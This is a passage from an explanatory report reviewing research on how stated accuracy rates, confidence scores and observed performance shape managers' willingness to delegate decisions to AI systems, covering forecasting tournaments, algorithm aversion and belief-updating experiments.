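However, an investor who hired the adviser with the higher accuracy would have chosen badly, because the managers were better than the best investor at picking the projects that raised the most. The projects raised anything from $10 to almost $482,000, so picking the few big winners was worth far more than ordering the rest correctly. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's raised only 50% as much. The managers made most of their mistakes among mediocre projects, where little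 money was at stake.

The 79% comes from comparing pairs of projects, so it is also not the chance that the model would make the right decision about a single venture. A model can often predict which of two projects will raise more without being able to predict whether either is worth backing. The percentage also depends on how similar the amounts raised are. The models did somewhat worse in a second sample of 26 projects, where 15.1% of the pairs ended within $100 of each other, compared with 5.3% in the first.

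When the researchers combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the result was less accurate than Gemini's alone. They warn that human review can make decisions worse when the AI is already much better at the task. But the investor and the model had made their rankings separately, so the researchers did not test what happens when a manager reads the model's reasoning and looks for errors. The projects' success also depended on how strangers responded to a short campaign, whereas the success of a market entry depends partly on how well the company carries it out, which nobody can judge from a 500-word summary.

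### Forecasting questions

Forecasting tournaments offer a better record of AI accuracy because they use many questions with deadlines and public answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pits AI bots against professional forecasters. In early 2026 it asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Forecasters answer with probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores better than one who gave it 60%, and if it does not happen, the first scores worse. A simple accuracy rate would count both forecasts the same.

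The bots have almost caught up with the professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

Another benchmark has produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. This comparison is less direct than the Metaculus one because it extrapolates from forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024.

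These tournaments compare forecasters on the same questions because a success rate means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record would impress nobody. A vendor's 99% accuracy rate also means little if most of the test cases were easy.

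A company could run a similar test on parts of a strategic decision by asking an AI system and its own planners a few hundred questions, such as whether a rival will launch a product before June or whether a tariff will take effect, and comparing their scores. It would also learn whether events the system rates as 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. If they do, the system's probability for a particular case is more useful than its average accuracy rate. The manager in the table who needs 84% could then delegate a decision when the system gives its choice a 95% chance of being right and keep one when it gives 60%. But a good record on tariffs and product launches doesn't show that the system will ask the right questions or weigh a possible loss as the company would.

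### Accuracy and the manager's aims

Two companies with identical forecasts can rightly make different decisions about a new market if only one could survive a failed entry. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) notes that many economic decisions have no answer that is correct for everyone, because they involve trade-offs, such as between a safer return and a higher one. The paper models what happens when people misjudge how closely an AI system shares their preferences.

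In the model, a user must choose an action in a situation, *ω*, that she can understand only by studying it, at a loss of *c*. Her ideal action is *ω* + *θ*, where *θ* is the difference between her preferences and the average user's. The AI system chooses *ω* + *b*, where *b* is its bias relative to the average user. She also loses the square of the distance between the action and her ideal, so her loss from delegating is (*b* − *θ*)².

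However, she expects the system to choose *ω* + *rb* + *ρθ*. Here *r* is the share of the system's bias that she anticipates, and *ρ* is the share of her own unusual preferences that she wrongly attributes to it. If the bias averages zero across situations and studying a situation reveals it fully, she delegates when:

*r*²E[*b*²] + (1 − *ρ*)²*θ*² < min(*σ*², *c*)

The left side is the average loss she expects from delegating. The right side is the smaller of the losses from her two alternatives. If she acts without studying the situation, her average loss is *σ*², the variance of *ω*. If she studies it, her loss is *c*. If she underestimates the bias or thinks the system shares her preferences, her estimate of the left side is too low and she delegates too often.

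Suppose a cautious company wants to invest €3 million less in a new market than a typical company would (*θ* = −3). The AI system always chooses the ideal amount for a typical company (*b* = 0), so it is never wrong by that standard, but delegating to it gives this company a loss of 9 in the model's units. If studying the market costs 5 and *σ*² is 16, the manager should study it. But if she assumes the system shares half of her company's caution (*ρ* = 0.5), she expects a loss of only 2.25 and mistakenly delegates.

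In the model, a better system can also leave people worse off. Suppose *σ*² is still 16 and a user with average preferences anticipates half of the system's bias (*r* = 0.5). With a constant bias of 9, she expects to lose 20.25 by delegating, so she never does. If the developers reduce the bias to 7, she expects to lose 12.25 and delegates whenever she would lose more than that by studying the situation. Her actual loss from delegating is then 49, whereas she would have lost only 16 on average by acting without studying. This cannot happen to a user who judges the system's bias correctly.

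He and colleagues also tested whether people make these mistakes. In January 2025, 300 people made choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing money, and in simple strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. On every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen, and the researchers found no evidence that experience with generative AI substantially reduced this tendency.

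The experiment measured beliefs about small personal choices, so the excessive delegation remains a prediction of the model. He and his colleagues accept that newer AI models may behave more as people expect on average. They think the tendency to project one's own preferences will last longer, because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same system. A manager can't notice this mistake from an accuracy rate, which measures how often the system meets a standard that someone else chose. She would learn more by giving the system some of her company's past decisions and checking whether it makes the same trade-offs.

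## How people interpret a stated accuracy rate

A stated accuracy rate can affect a manager's decision only if she notices it, believes it, and judges whether it is good compared with what she expected and with what she could do herself. If she doesn't do all three, she may treat 80% and 99% alike. Samland suggested that participants may not have processed the number, or may not have believed that an AI system could be 99% accurate.

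### Noticing and understanding the figure

Samland excluded anyone who could not recall the accuracy rate, so the null result cannot come from people who never noticed it. But someone can remember "80%" and still decide without considering that one decision in five would be wrong.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested whether poor understanding of an accuracy rate stops people from using it. After exclusions, 281 participants each approved or rejected ten loan applications. Each application listed twelve details, such as income, credit history and loan size. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI system's recommendation and made a final decision. They received a bonus of 10 pence for each correct final decision.

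One group of 87 people saw only the recommendation. A second group of 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the same figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine or the punctuality of French trains. The system was right about seven of the ten loans.

The accuracy rate appeared beside every recommendation, so it was hard to miss, but it had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer, or on how much they trusted it. People made the right final decision 54% of the time when they saw only the recommendation and 55% of the time when they also saw the accuracy rate. People who read one of the analogies were right only 48% of the time, about half a standard deviation below those who read the bare percentage. The difference across the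 three groups was significant (p = 0.003).

Skill with numbers made little difference either. In a study by He and colleagues, participants rated their own numeracy. Among those who read an analogy, these ratings had almost no correlation with agreement with the system (−0.02) or switching (0.07). Across all three groups, the quarter who rated themselves least numerate agreed with the system in 71% of final decisions, compared with 69% for the quarter who rated themselves most numerate. Self-ratings are an imperfect measure, since people who misread percentages may not know that they do. But of the 57 people who criticised the analogies, 14 wrote that the percentage was enough by itself.

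How people interpret an analogy also depends on what they know and think about the thing it mentions. One participant distrusted the system because they thought weather forecasts were usually wrong, and others knew nothing about French trains. The researchers suspect that the analogies drew attention to the system's mistakes and made following it feel riskier than deciding alone. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw all three kinds of analogy, and the analogies again did not help them judge when to follow the system.

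This null result has some of the same limits as Samland's. The groups that did not see an analogy had 87 and 92 people, which makes the minimum detectable effect about 0.42 standard deviations, so a small effect of the accuracy rate could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also compared a stated accuracy rate of 75% with no stated rate, rather than with a higher or lower one.

The wording of the figure may matter more than an explanation of it. A 99% accuracy rate is only about a quarter higher than an 80% rate, but the error rates, 1% and 20%, differ twentyfold. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute presented the same information to people making medical judgements as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error protected their decisions from the AI's biases better than emphasising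 its accuracy. Samland used only the accuracy wording, which makes the difference between the two systems look small.

Participants in Samland's experiment had therefore read the number and probably understood it, but they may not have thought about what it implied. Real managers might think about it more carefully. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* cites earlier research in which people who had to answer for a judgement paid more attention to the information behind it. Samland told participants that they would be accountable, but the survey took only three minutes and nobody was going to question them afterwards.

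### Believing the figure

People often act on accuracy information, which suggests that they generally believe it. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgement. They varied whether participants were told how accurate each source was. Telling participants this increased their use of advice from all three sources, and they used the more accurate sources more, whatever their type.

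Participants also expected the human-in-the-loop systems to be more accurate than the other two sources, but they did not use those systems' advice more. A stated accuracy rate may therefore influence people in a way that a vague expectation does not.

A claim of 99% accuracy in corporate strategy is much harder to believe than a claim of 80%. The best AI model in the Kickstarter study by Csaszar and colleagues reached only 79% accuracy on an easier task. An informed reader might therefore accept the 80% figure but dismiss the 99% figure as a sales claim.

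General scepticism about vendors would not explain Samland's null result. If everyone took ten points off the stated rates of 99% and 80%, the rates would still differ, at 89% and 70%. The difference would disappear only if people doubted the higher figure far more, for example by treating 99% as about 80%.

Samland suggested that participants might find a 99% accuracy rate especially implausible for a decision with an ethical side. If so, the rate should have mattered less for the plant closure than for the market entry. On average it mattered more, but the averages are so imprecise that they are only weak evidence against the explanation.

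Other experiments show that people give good AI advice less weight than it deserves. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) reports that people who were truthfully told an AI was right 90% of the time reached only 65% accuracy with its help. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes an experiment in which people made better decisions when the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence. The AI was better at the task than they were, but they made too little use of its advice when it was presented with less confidence. Either disbelief in the AI or too much faith in their own answers could explain both results.

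Information about who else uses a system can also make it more credible. Samland told every participant that other companies already used the AI, which may have reassured people who read the lower accuracy figure and narrowed the gap. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the stated accuracy and what they tell people about the system's users. In *Why trust an algorithm?*, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018) varied the information they gave in a simpler setting, where people solving mazes could pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect.

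People may believe a stated accuracy rate without changing what they do. Cillo and colleagues found that, for each source of advice, people who thought the advice was more accurate also used it more. But in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) found that advice influenced people's guesses regardless of how good they believed it was, even in a laboratory task that paid them more for guessing well.

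### Comparing the figure with an expectation

People who receive no accuracy rate still have some expectation of how good an AI system is. In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, as summarised by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, people who saw no figure agreed with the model in about 75% of their final decisions. Telling people that the model was 60% or 70% accurate made no difference, but telling them it was 90% or 95% accurate raised agreement to about 80%. Perhaps people already assumed that the model was moderately accurate, so only the higher figures raised their expectations. The stated accuracy rate of 75% in the loan experiment may have had no effect for the same reason.

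People may also judge a stated accuracy rate against a target. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes research by Berkeley Dietvorst in which people considered whether an algorithm would meet their performance goal rather than whether it would outperform a human. In one study, participants kept to human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm was better, because they had learned that it usually fell short of their goal. By this reasoning, an executive who expects a system to be right 90% of the time would reject one that is right 80% of the time, even if her own record is 65%.

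Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer a more general account in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. A forecast that is off by two units seems much worse than a perfect one, while a forecast that is off by 12 seems only a little worse than one that is off by 10.

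A simple formula shows how this works:

perceived badness = error^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1

If *a* is 0.5, perceived badness is the square root of the error. Increasing the error from 0 (a perfect forecast) to 2 adds 1.41 to perceived badness, but increasing it from 10 to 12 adds only 0.30.

People can prefer a forecaster who is worse on average if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the last. Suppose a planner's sales forecasts are exactly right half the time and off by 20 units the other half, while an algorithm's are always off by eight. The planner's average error is larger, at ten units. But if perceived badness is the square root of the error, the planner averages 2.24 and the algorithm 2.83, so the planner seems better. In one experiment that Chicago Booth describes, people paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to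 other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

The preference matters most when outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best possible algorithm is then unlikely to make a perfect forecast. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people became more likely to choose their own predictions over the algorithm's as uncertainty increased. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

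Diminishing sensitivity makes mediocre systems harder to tell apart, but it should make a nearly perfect one stand out. If the square-root formula also applies to the number of mistakes in 100 decisions, the perceived badness is 1 for a 99% accurate system, 4.47 for an 80% accurate one, and 6.24 for a 61% accurate one. The perceived difference between 99% and 80% is about twice as large as the difference between 80% and 61%, although both pairs are 19 points apart.

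The two systems would seem alike only if the first mistake caused almost all the damage. If *a* were 0.1, for example, the 80% accurate system would seem only 35% worse than the 99% accurate one.

The theory is also difficult to apply to strategic decisions because Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far forecasts were from the truth, whereas an accuracy rate counts each decision as right or wrong. A market entry that barely breaks even may count as a success in the vendor's test but fall far short of what the executive hoped for. She might then think that neither system is likely to find an excellent opportunity and prefer her own judgement to both. That would explain a general reluctance to delegate, but Samland's participants leaned slightly towards delegating.

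### Comparing the figure with one's own ability

A manager who believes she is right 85% of the time has good reason to ignore a system that is right 75% of the time. If she is mistaken, it is because she overestimates her own accuracy rather than because she misjudges the system's.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju think this is the most likely reason that people in the loan experiment did not make better use of the system. In a pilot study, 20 people who worked without the system got only 43% of the loans right. Participants in the main experiment averaged 52%, but they would have been right 70% of the time if they had always followed the system. Someone who knew she was wrong more often than not would have had a strong reason to follow a 75% accurate system.

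However, the researchers did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so overconfidence is an inference. It also explains only part of the poor performance, because about half of the participants' errors came from agreeing with the system when it was wrong. The other half came from rejecting correct advice, as overconfidence would predict.

Broader research on advice supports the idea that people favour their own opinions. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes work by the psychologist Joshua Zonca and colleagues, who identify this egocentric bias as one of two main reasons people make poor use of advisers. Zonca adds that people should consider how competent an adviser is, not just how sure the adviser sounds.

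This bias may have been weaker in Samland's experiment. Most people have some idea of whether they would lend money to a stranger, but probably few of Samland's participants had ever considered closing a factory. If they doubted their own ability to decide, both systems could have seemed good enough. Experienced executives are probably more confident in their own judgement, rightly or not, and may think that only the 99% system would decide better than they would.

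### Perceived capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer AI to humans only if the AI seems more capable and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise. Their paper, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, the largest body of evidence on whether people prefer AI or humans.

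The supplementary analyses give the average preference for each combination in standard deviations, with eight outliers removed. Positive numbers mean that people favoured AI.

| Perceived capability | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Greater AI capability was associated with a much stronger preference for AI when people thought personal treatment was unnecessary, but it made almost no difference when they thought personal treatment was necessary. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example of a task for which people prefer AI, and skin cancer diagnosis as one for which they want personal treatment even though AI performs well.

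Market entry probably resembles sales forecasting more closely than plant closure does. But a chief executive who thinks her company is unlike any other may believe its strategy also needs individual attention. People can also disagree about how personal a decision is. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may see screening job applications as impersonal while the applicants find it very personal. The executives who close a plant and the workers who lose their jobs could differ in the same way.

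If Qin and colleagues are right, a higher accuracy rate should increase willingness to delegate by more for a market entry than for a plant closure. As with disbelief in the 99% figure, Samland's averages show the opposite pattern but are too imprecise to be conclusive.

The meta-analysis is also only indirect evidence about stated accuracy. Coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much personal treatment the task needed. The meta-analysis therefore compares tasks, such as forecasting sales and recommending films, that also differ in many other ways. It does not show what happens when people learn that a system for one task is more accurate than they thought. Preferences also varied widely between studies of similar tasks.

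Qin and colleagues found stronger preferences for AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, and in studies where each participant saw only one version of the case. Samland's survey had both features, so its participants may have been more favourable to AI than people making real decisions would be.

The studies in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, and many people's views of AI have changed since then. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a separate meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes from research on consumers, found a smaller average preference against AI, of 0.21 standard deviations, and describes resistance to it as rapidly evolving. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which draws on 287 effect sizes and more than 119,000 people, also lists capability among the main influences on acceptance. Beliefs about accuracy therefore probably affect willingness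 to delegate, but these results don't show whether a vendor's stated accuracy rate can change those beliefs.

### Confidence in a single answer

An overall accuracy rate does not help a manager decide which of a system's answers to follow. In the loan experiment, the same 75% appeared beside both good and bad recommendations. A confidence score is more specific because it estimates the probability that one particular answer is correct (*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, 2024).

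People respond strongly to an AI's confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that participants switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence score was high. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of misleading scores by giving 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own.

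In one study, an AI answered about half of the puzzles correctly. Its confidence was appropriate on eight puzzles (high for a correct answer or low for a wrong one), misleading on seven, and medium on the other five. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence was appropriate, but by only 2 points when it was misleading. People often accepted wrong answers given with high confidence and rejected correct ones given with low confidence.

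High and low labels were almost as likely to mislead participants as to help them, but people followed them anyway. This suggests that people do not ignore all information about accuracy. They may use it more when it concerns the answer in front of them, although nobody in this experiment received an overall accuracy rate. The labels were words rather than percentages because the researchers worried that people would interpret a number such as 75% differently.

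With enough practice, people can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026), 200 participants predicted whether an AI's answers were correct. The AI's stated confidence was accurate for one group, too high for another, too low for a third, and reversed for a fourth, so that high confidence meant a probable mistake. All four groups got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they had 50 trials to learn, and few executives will make 50 market entries with the same AI system.

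## Stated accuracy compared with performance people observe

A vendor's stated accuracy rate may be based on hundreds of cases, but the vendor chose them, and they may come from other industries. A manager's experience with the system comes from her own company but may cover only a handful of cases. If the stated rate differs from the accuracy she has seen, she has to decide how much weight to give each.

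### Weighing a claim against a track record

One method is to treat the stated accuracy as if it were a number of past cases. Suppose it is worth *n* cases at a success rate of *s*, and the manager then sees the system get *k* out of *m* new cases right. Her new estimate of its accuracy is:

(*n* × *s* + *k*) / (*n* + *m*)

This is a simple form of Bayes' rule. The table shows what happens if the AI's stated accuracy is 90% and the manager sees it answer five out of ten questions correctly.

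| What the stated 90% is worth | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | (9 + 5) / 20 | 70% |
| 100 cases | (90 + 5) / 110 | 86% |
| 500 cases | (450 + 5) / 510 | 89% |

The right value of *n* depends on both the number of tests the vendor ran and their relevance to the company. The vendor in the earlier example tested its system on 500 market entries by consumer-goods firms. A consumer-goods company might reasonably count nearly all of them, while a machinery maker might decide that 500 entries in another industry are no more informative than ten in its own.

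The formula can also lower the accuracy estimate too little after poor results. A system that is right 90% of the time will get five or fewer of ten independent cases right in only about one in 600 sets of ten, so a result that bad suggests the claim doesn't apply to this company. Suppose the manager initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the 90% rate applies to her market and a 20% chance that the system is right only 60% of the time there. After the system gets five of ten cases right, she should lower the chance that the claim applies to about 3%, and her estimate of the system's accuracy from 84% to 61%.

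### Trust before and after feedback

The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues show how people combine the two kinds of evidence. In the first, 1,994 people each made forty predictions. Each time, they answered alone, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. Those who received a stated accuracy rate saw it again beside every prediction. After twenty cases, each participant saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

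Differences in stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and 1.4% after it. The share fell from 3.6% to 0.7% for agreement with the model and from 4.9% to 0.8% for trust ratings.

These percentages exaggerate the change because they depend on the square of the differences between groups. If the spread of answers stayed about the same, the differences shrank by somewhat more than half. Observing twenty cases therefore reduced much of the stated accuracy's influence, but not all of it. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference at either stage, though far more than 10 cents is at stake in a strategic decision.

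A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated figure still affected people after they learned that the model had got every case right, but it had no detectable effect after they learned that the model had scored 55%.

In the third experiment, which used a wider gap, 1,042 people read that the model was either 50% or 90% accurate and later learned that it had got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty cases right. Everyone then saw identical predictions for the last twenty. Whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, observed accuracy affected how often people followed those predictions. Stated accuracy also had an effect at every level of observed accuracy.

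In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, including the groups that had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% and then learned that the model had scored 80%. Only 3.4% of participants scored at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own, not just with its stated accuracy, and trusted it more because it had done better than they had.

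The one exception was people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. They did not follow it significantly more, even if they had scored lower themselves. If a vendor overstates a system's accuracy, users may therefore trust it less than they otherwise would after seeing it outperform them. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the only evidence for the exception is that trust did not rise significantly.

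### Adding a confidence score

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same task to test three signals together. Their 1,224 participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and learned halfway through that it had got 55% or 95% of the first twenty cases right. The model also gave a confidence score with each prediction, between 0.5 and 0.8 for half of the participants and between 0.8 and 1 for the other half.

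The table shows how much each signal mattered after the feedback, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Stated accuracy: 90% rather than 60% | Observed accuracy: 95% rather than 55% | Confidence: high rather than low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model's predictions are right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 | No clear effect |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | No clear effect |
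| Self-reported trust | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 | No clear effect |

Observed accuracy affected switching about four times as much as stated accuracy did. This is partly because the observed rates were 40 points apart and the stated rates only 30, but the effect per point was still about three times as large. A higher stated accuracy increased switching only when the model had a good record, apparently because a good record makes a vendor's claim credible.

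The confidence scores changed what people said they believed but did not clearly change what they did. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants used the score as an anchor because they saw it just before estimating, on the same scale, how likely the prediction was to be right. People may also have treated the accuracy rates as facts and the confidence scores as opinion. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that people followed confident predictions more, but their participants saw no accuracy rates.

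Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people relied too heavily on twenty cases. If the stated 90% came from 500 comparable cases and the model then got only 11 of the next 20 right, a reasonable estimate of its accuracy would still be 89%. But participants could not know how comparable the vendor's cases were. Yin and colleagues point out that relying on one's own observations is probably sensible when the cases used to test a system differ greatly from those it handles in use.

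In both sets of experiments, participants saw only total scores for themselves and the model, not which predictions were wrong. The "observed" accuracy was therefore a percentage on a screen, like the stated accuracy. It probably influenced participants more because it described cases they had worked on themselves and because they could compare it with their own score. These experiments cannot show how people respond when they watch a system make a particular mistake.

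### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed people a statistical model's mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class. The model, based on past students' records, made the same predictions. Participants read that thoughtful analysts had built the model, but the description did not include an accuracy rate.

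Some participants first saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results. Others made their own predictions and saw how those turned out, and a third group saw both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. Choosing the model was full delegation, because participants made the choice once, for all ten students, before seeing any of the model's predictions for them.

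People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although its average error was about 22 percentiles and theirs was about 27. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

Seeing the model's results also lowered people's confidence in it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. People who had seen both the model's results and their own were about equally confident in the model (2.63) and in themselves (2.66). Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human forecast. A manager may therefore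 let a system decide only if it seems clearly better than she is, which is also how she would act if she valued keeping control.

Some of this loss of confidence was probably reasonable. The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so the model was right only about 18% of the time by the standard that determined participants' pay. Someone who expected a sophisticated model to do much better had good reason to think less of it after 15 cases. But choosing a human forecaster instead was a mistake, because the human was right only 14% of the time.

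The effect also appeared in an easier task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which the model made about half as much error as the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this study with 410 people and repeated it with 1,036, because some of their earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results. Among people who had seen the model beat them, the aversion was not statistically significant in the smaller study (p = 0.111) but was in the larger one (p = 0.002). In a further study, people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. Seeing the model perform also made them less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgement does not fully explain the aversion.

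### What later experiments add

Three later studies qualify this finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A manager might therefore accept an AI system's budget for a market entry if she can adjust it by 5%, but she can't make a similar adjustment to the yes-or-no decision of whether to enter the market.

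Yin and colleagues' results look like the opposite of algorithm aversion, because people trusted the model more after learning that it had been wrong in four cases out of twenty. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Participants in the speed-dating task saw a total instead of individual mistakes, the model was right 80% of the time, and people could still overrule it in each case. Nobody has varied these details one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

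Mistakes seem to affect trust more than successes do when people discover them one by one. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Kun Yu and others in which people used an automated system to check items from a simulated factory line without being told how accurate it was. Their trust settled at a level that matched the system's accuracy, but failures changed it more than successes did.

People can also misjudge a system's accuracy after watching its whole record. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept a system's accuracy constant and asked people how accurate it seemed. People thought that over time the system got worse at finding objects in photographs but better at identifying the topic of a text.

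The researchers attribute the difference to subjectivity. An object is either in a particular place or not, but people can disagree about which words reveal a text's topic. If the researchers are right, a manager who works with an AI system on strategy, where good answers are often a matter of opinion, might come to think the system is improving when it isn't. But photographs and texts differ in many other ways, and neither task resembles a business decision.

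### From beliefs to delegation

The 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues tracked how an AI performed in front of participants, how accurate they believed it was, and whether they delegated to it. Participants made ten decisions in each of the three tasks. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time in checking grammar, 60% in planning travel and 90% in answering questions about images. Each time, participants chose between answering themselves and an option to "let the AI answer for you". They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

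The description of the procedure mentions the AI's answer only in the feedback after participants chose. If they could not see the answer before choosing, their choice was closer to delegation than the researchers' phrase "accepting the AI's output" suggests.

To calculate how far each person's estimate should have moved, the researchers asked what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The answers showed how many past cases each person's initial belief was worth (the *n* in the formula above). Participants moved their estimates 52% as far as the formula required, and between 47% and 49% as far in the other versions of the analysis. For example, a manager who treats a stated 90% as worth ten past cases should lower her estimate to 70% after seeing the AI get five of ten answers right. Moving half as far would leave her estimate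 at 80%.

This may not conflict with the finding that people quickly abandon algorithms that make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured a single choice between two forecasters, and a small change in belief can reverse a choice if the person was close to indifferent. The estimate of about half also averages over right and wrong answers, so people could have reacted more strongly to the wrong ones.

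People's beliefs about the AI predicted delegation well. The odds of delegating were about 21% higher for each extra 10 points of accuracy they perceived in the AI, and about 14% lower for each extra 10 points of confidence in their own ability. If a higher stated accuracy raised perceived accuracy from 80% to 99%, this relationship implies that someone who would otherwise have delegated half the time would delegate about 59% of the time.

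Stated accuracy may change beliefs much less than that. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, before receiving feedback, people told that the weaker model was 90% accurate rated its predictions only 2.7 points more likely to be right than people told 60%. At that rate, the 19-point gap between Samland's two figures would change beliefs by less than two points and raise delegation from 50% to about 51%. This rough calculation compares very different tasks and probably underestimates the effect. People may have based their estimates mainly on the confidence scores, and the same 30-point gap raised switching to the model's prediction by 5.5 points.

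Biswas and colleagues' results depend heavily on a controlled simulation. Real participants earned bonuses for performance, but the researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance and fixed how many would be wrong. They built travel problems with a single correct itinerary so that they could mark every answer right or wrong. They acknowledge that many real uses of AI don't provide such clear, immediate feedback. The experiment did not vary a stated accuracy rate, so it shows how beliefs relate to delegation but not whether a vendor can change those beliefs.

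### Feedback loops among store managers

There is some evidence from real work that managers' appraisals of an AI and their willingness to delegate to it reinforce each other. Researchers who followed 875 store managers over time found that each manager's appraisal of the AI's performance affected how much they were willing to delegate to it, which in turn affected how they judged it later. Managers who recognised what the AI could do tended to be very willing to delegate to it and worked with it more and more, while others gradually reduced its role.

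The researchers used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to infer managers' willingness to delegate, which can't be observed directly, from a sequence of their behaviour. The model can show how willingness and behaviour change together. Managers who were highly willing to delegate also tended to perform better. Because managers were not randomly assigned to delegate more or less, this could mean that delegation improved their results or that better managers were quicker to see where the AI was useful.

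Chance could start such a loop. If a system is right 75% of the time, about one manager in six will see it get at least two of the first three decisions wrong. If those managers stop delegating, they may never see the later successes that would have corrected their impression. A stated accuracy rate could be most useful at this point, because a manager who treats it like a hundred observed cases will not stop delegating after only three decisions. It is unknown whether real managers use it that way.

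Store managers can learn from a feedback loop like this because they make similar decisions repeatedly, but a chief executive who delegates a decision about entering a market and dislikes the result may not face another for years.

### When people cannot judge what they see

Observing a system's work is useful only if the observer can tell good work from bad. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model with an AI agent. The model had to predict which employees would leave a firm, but the instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left.

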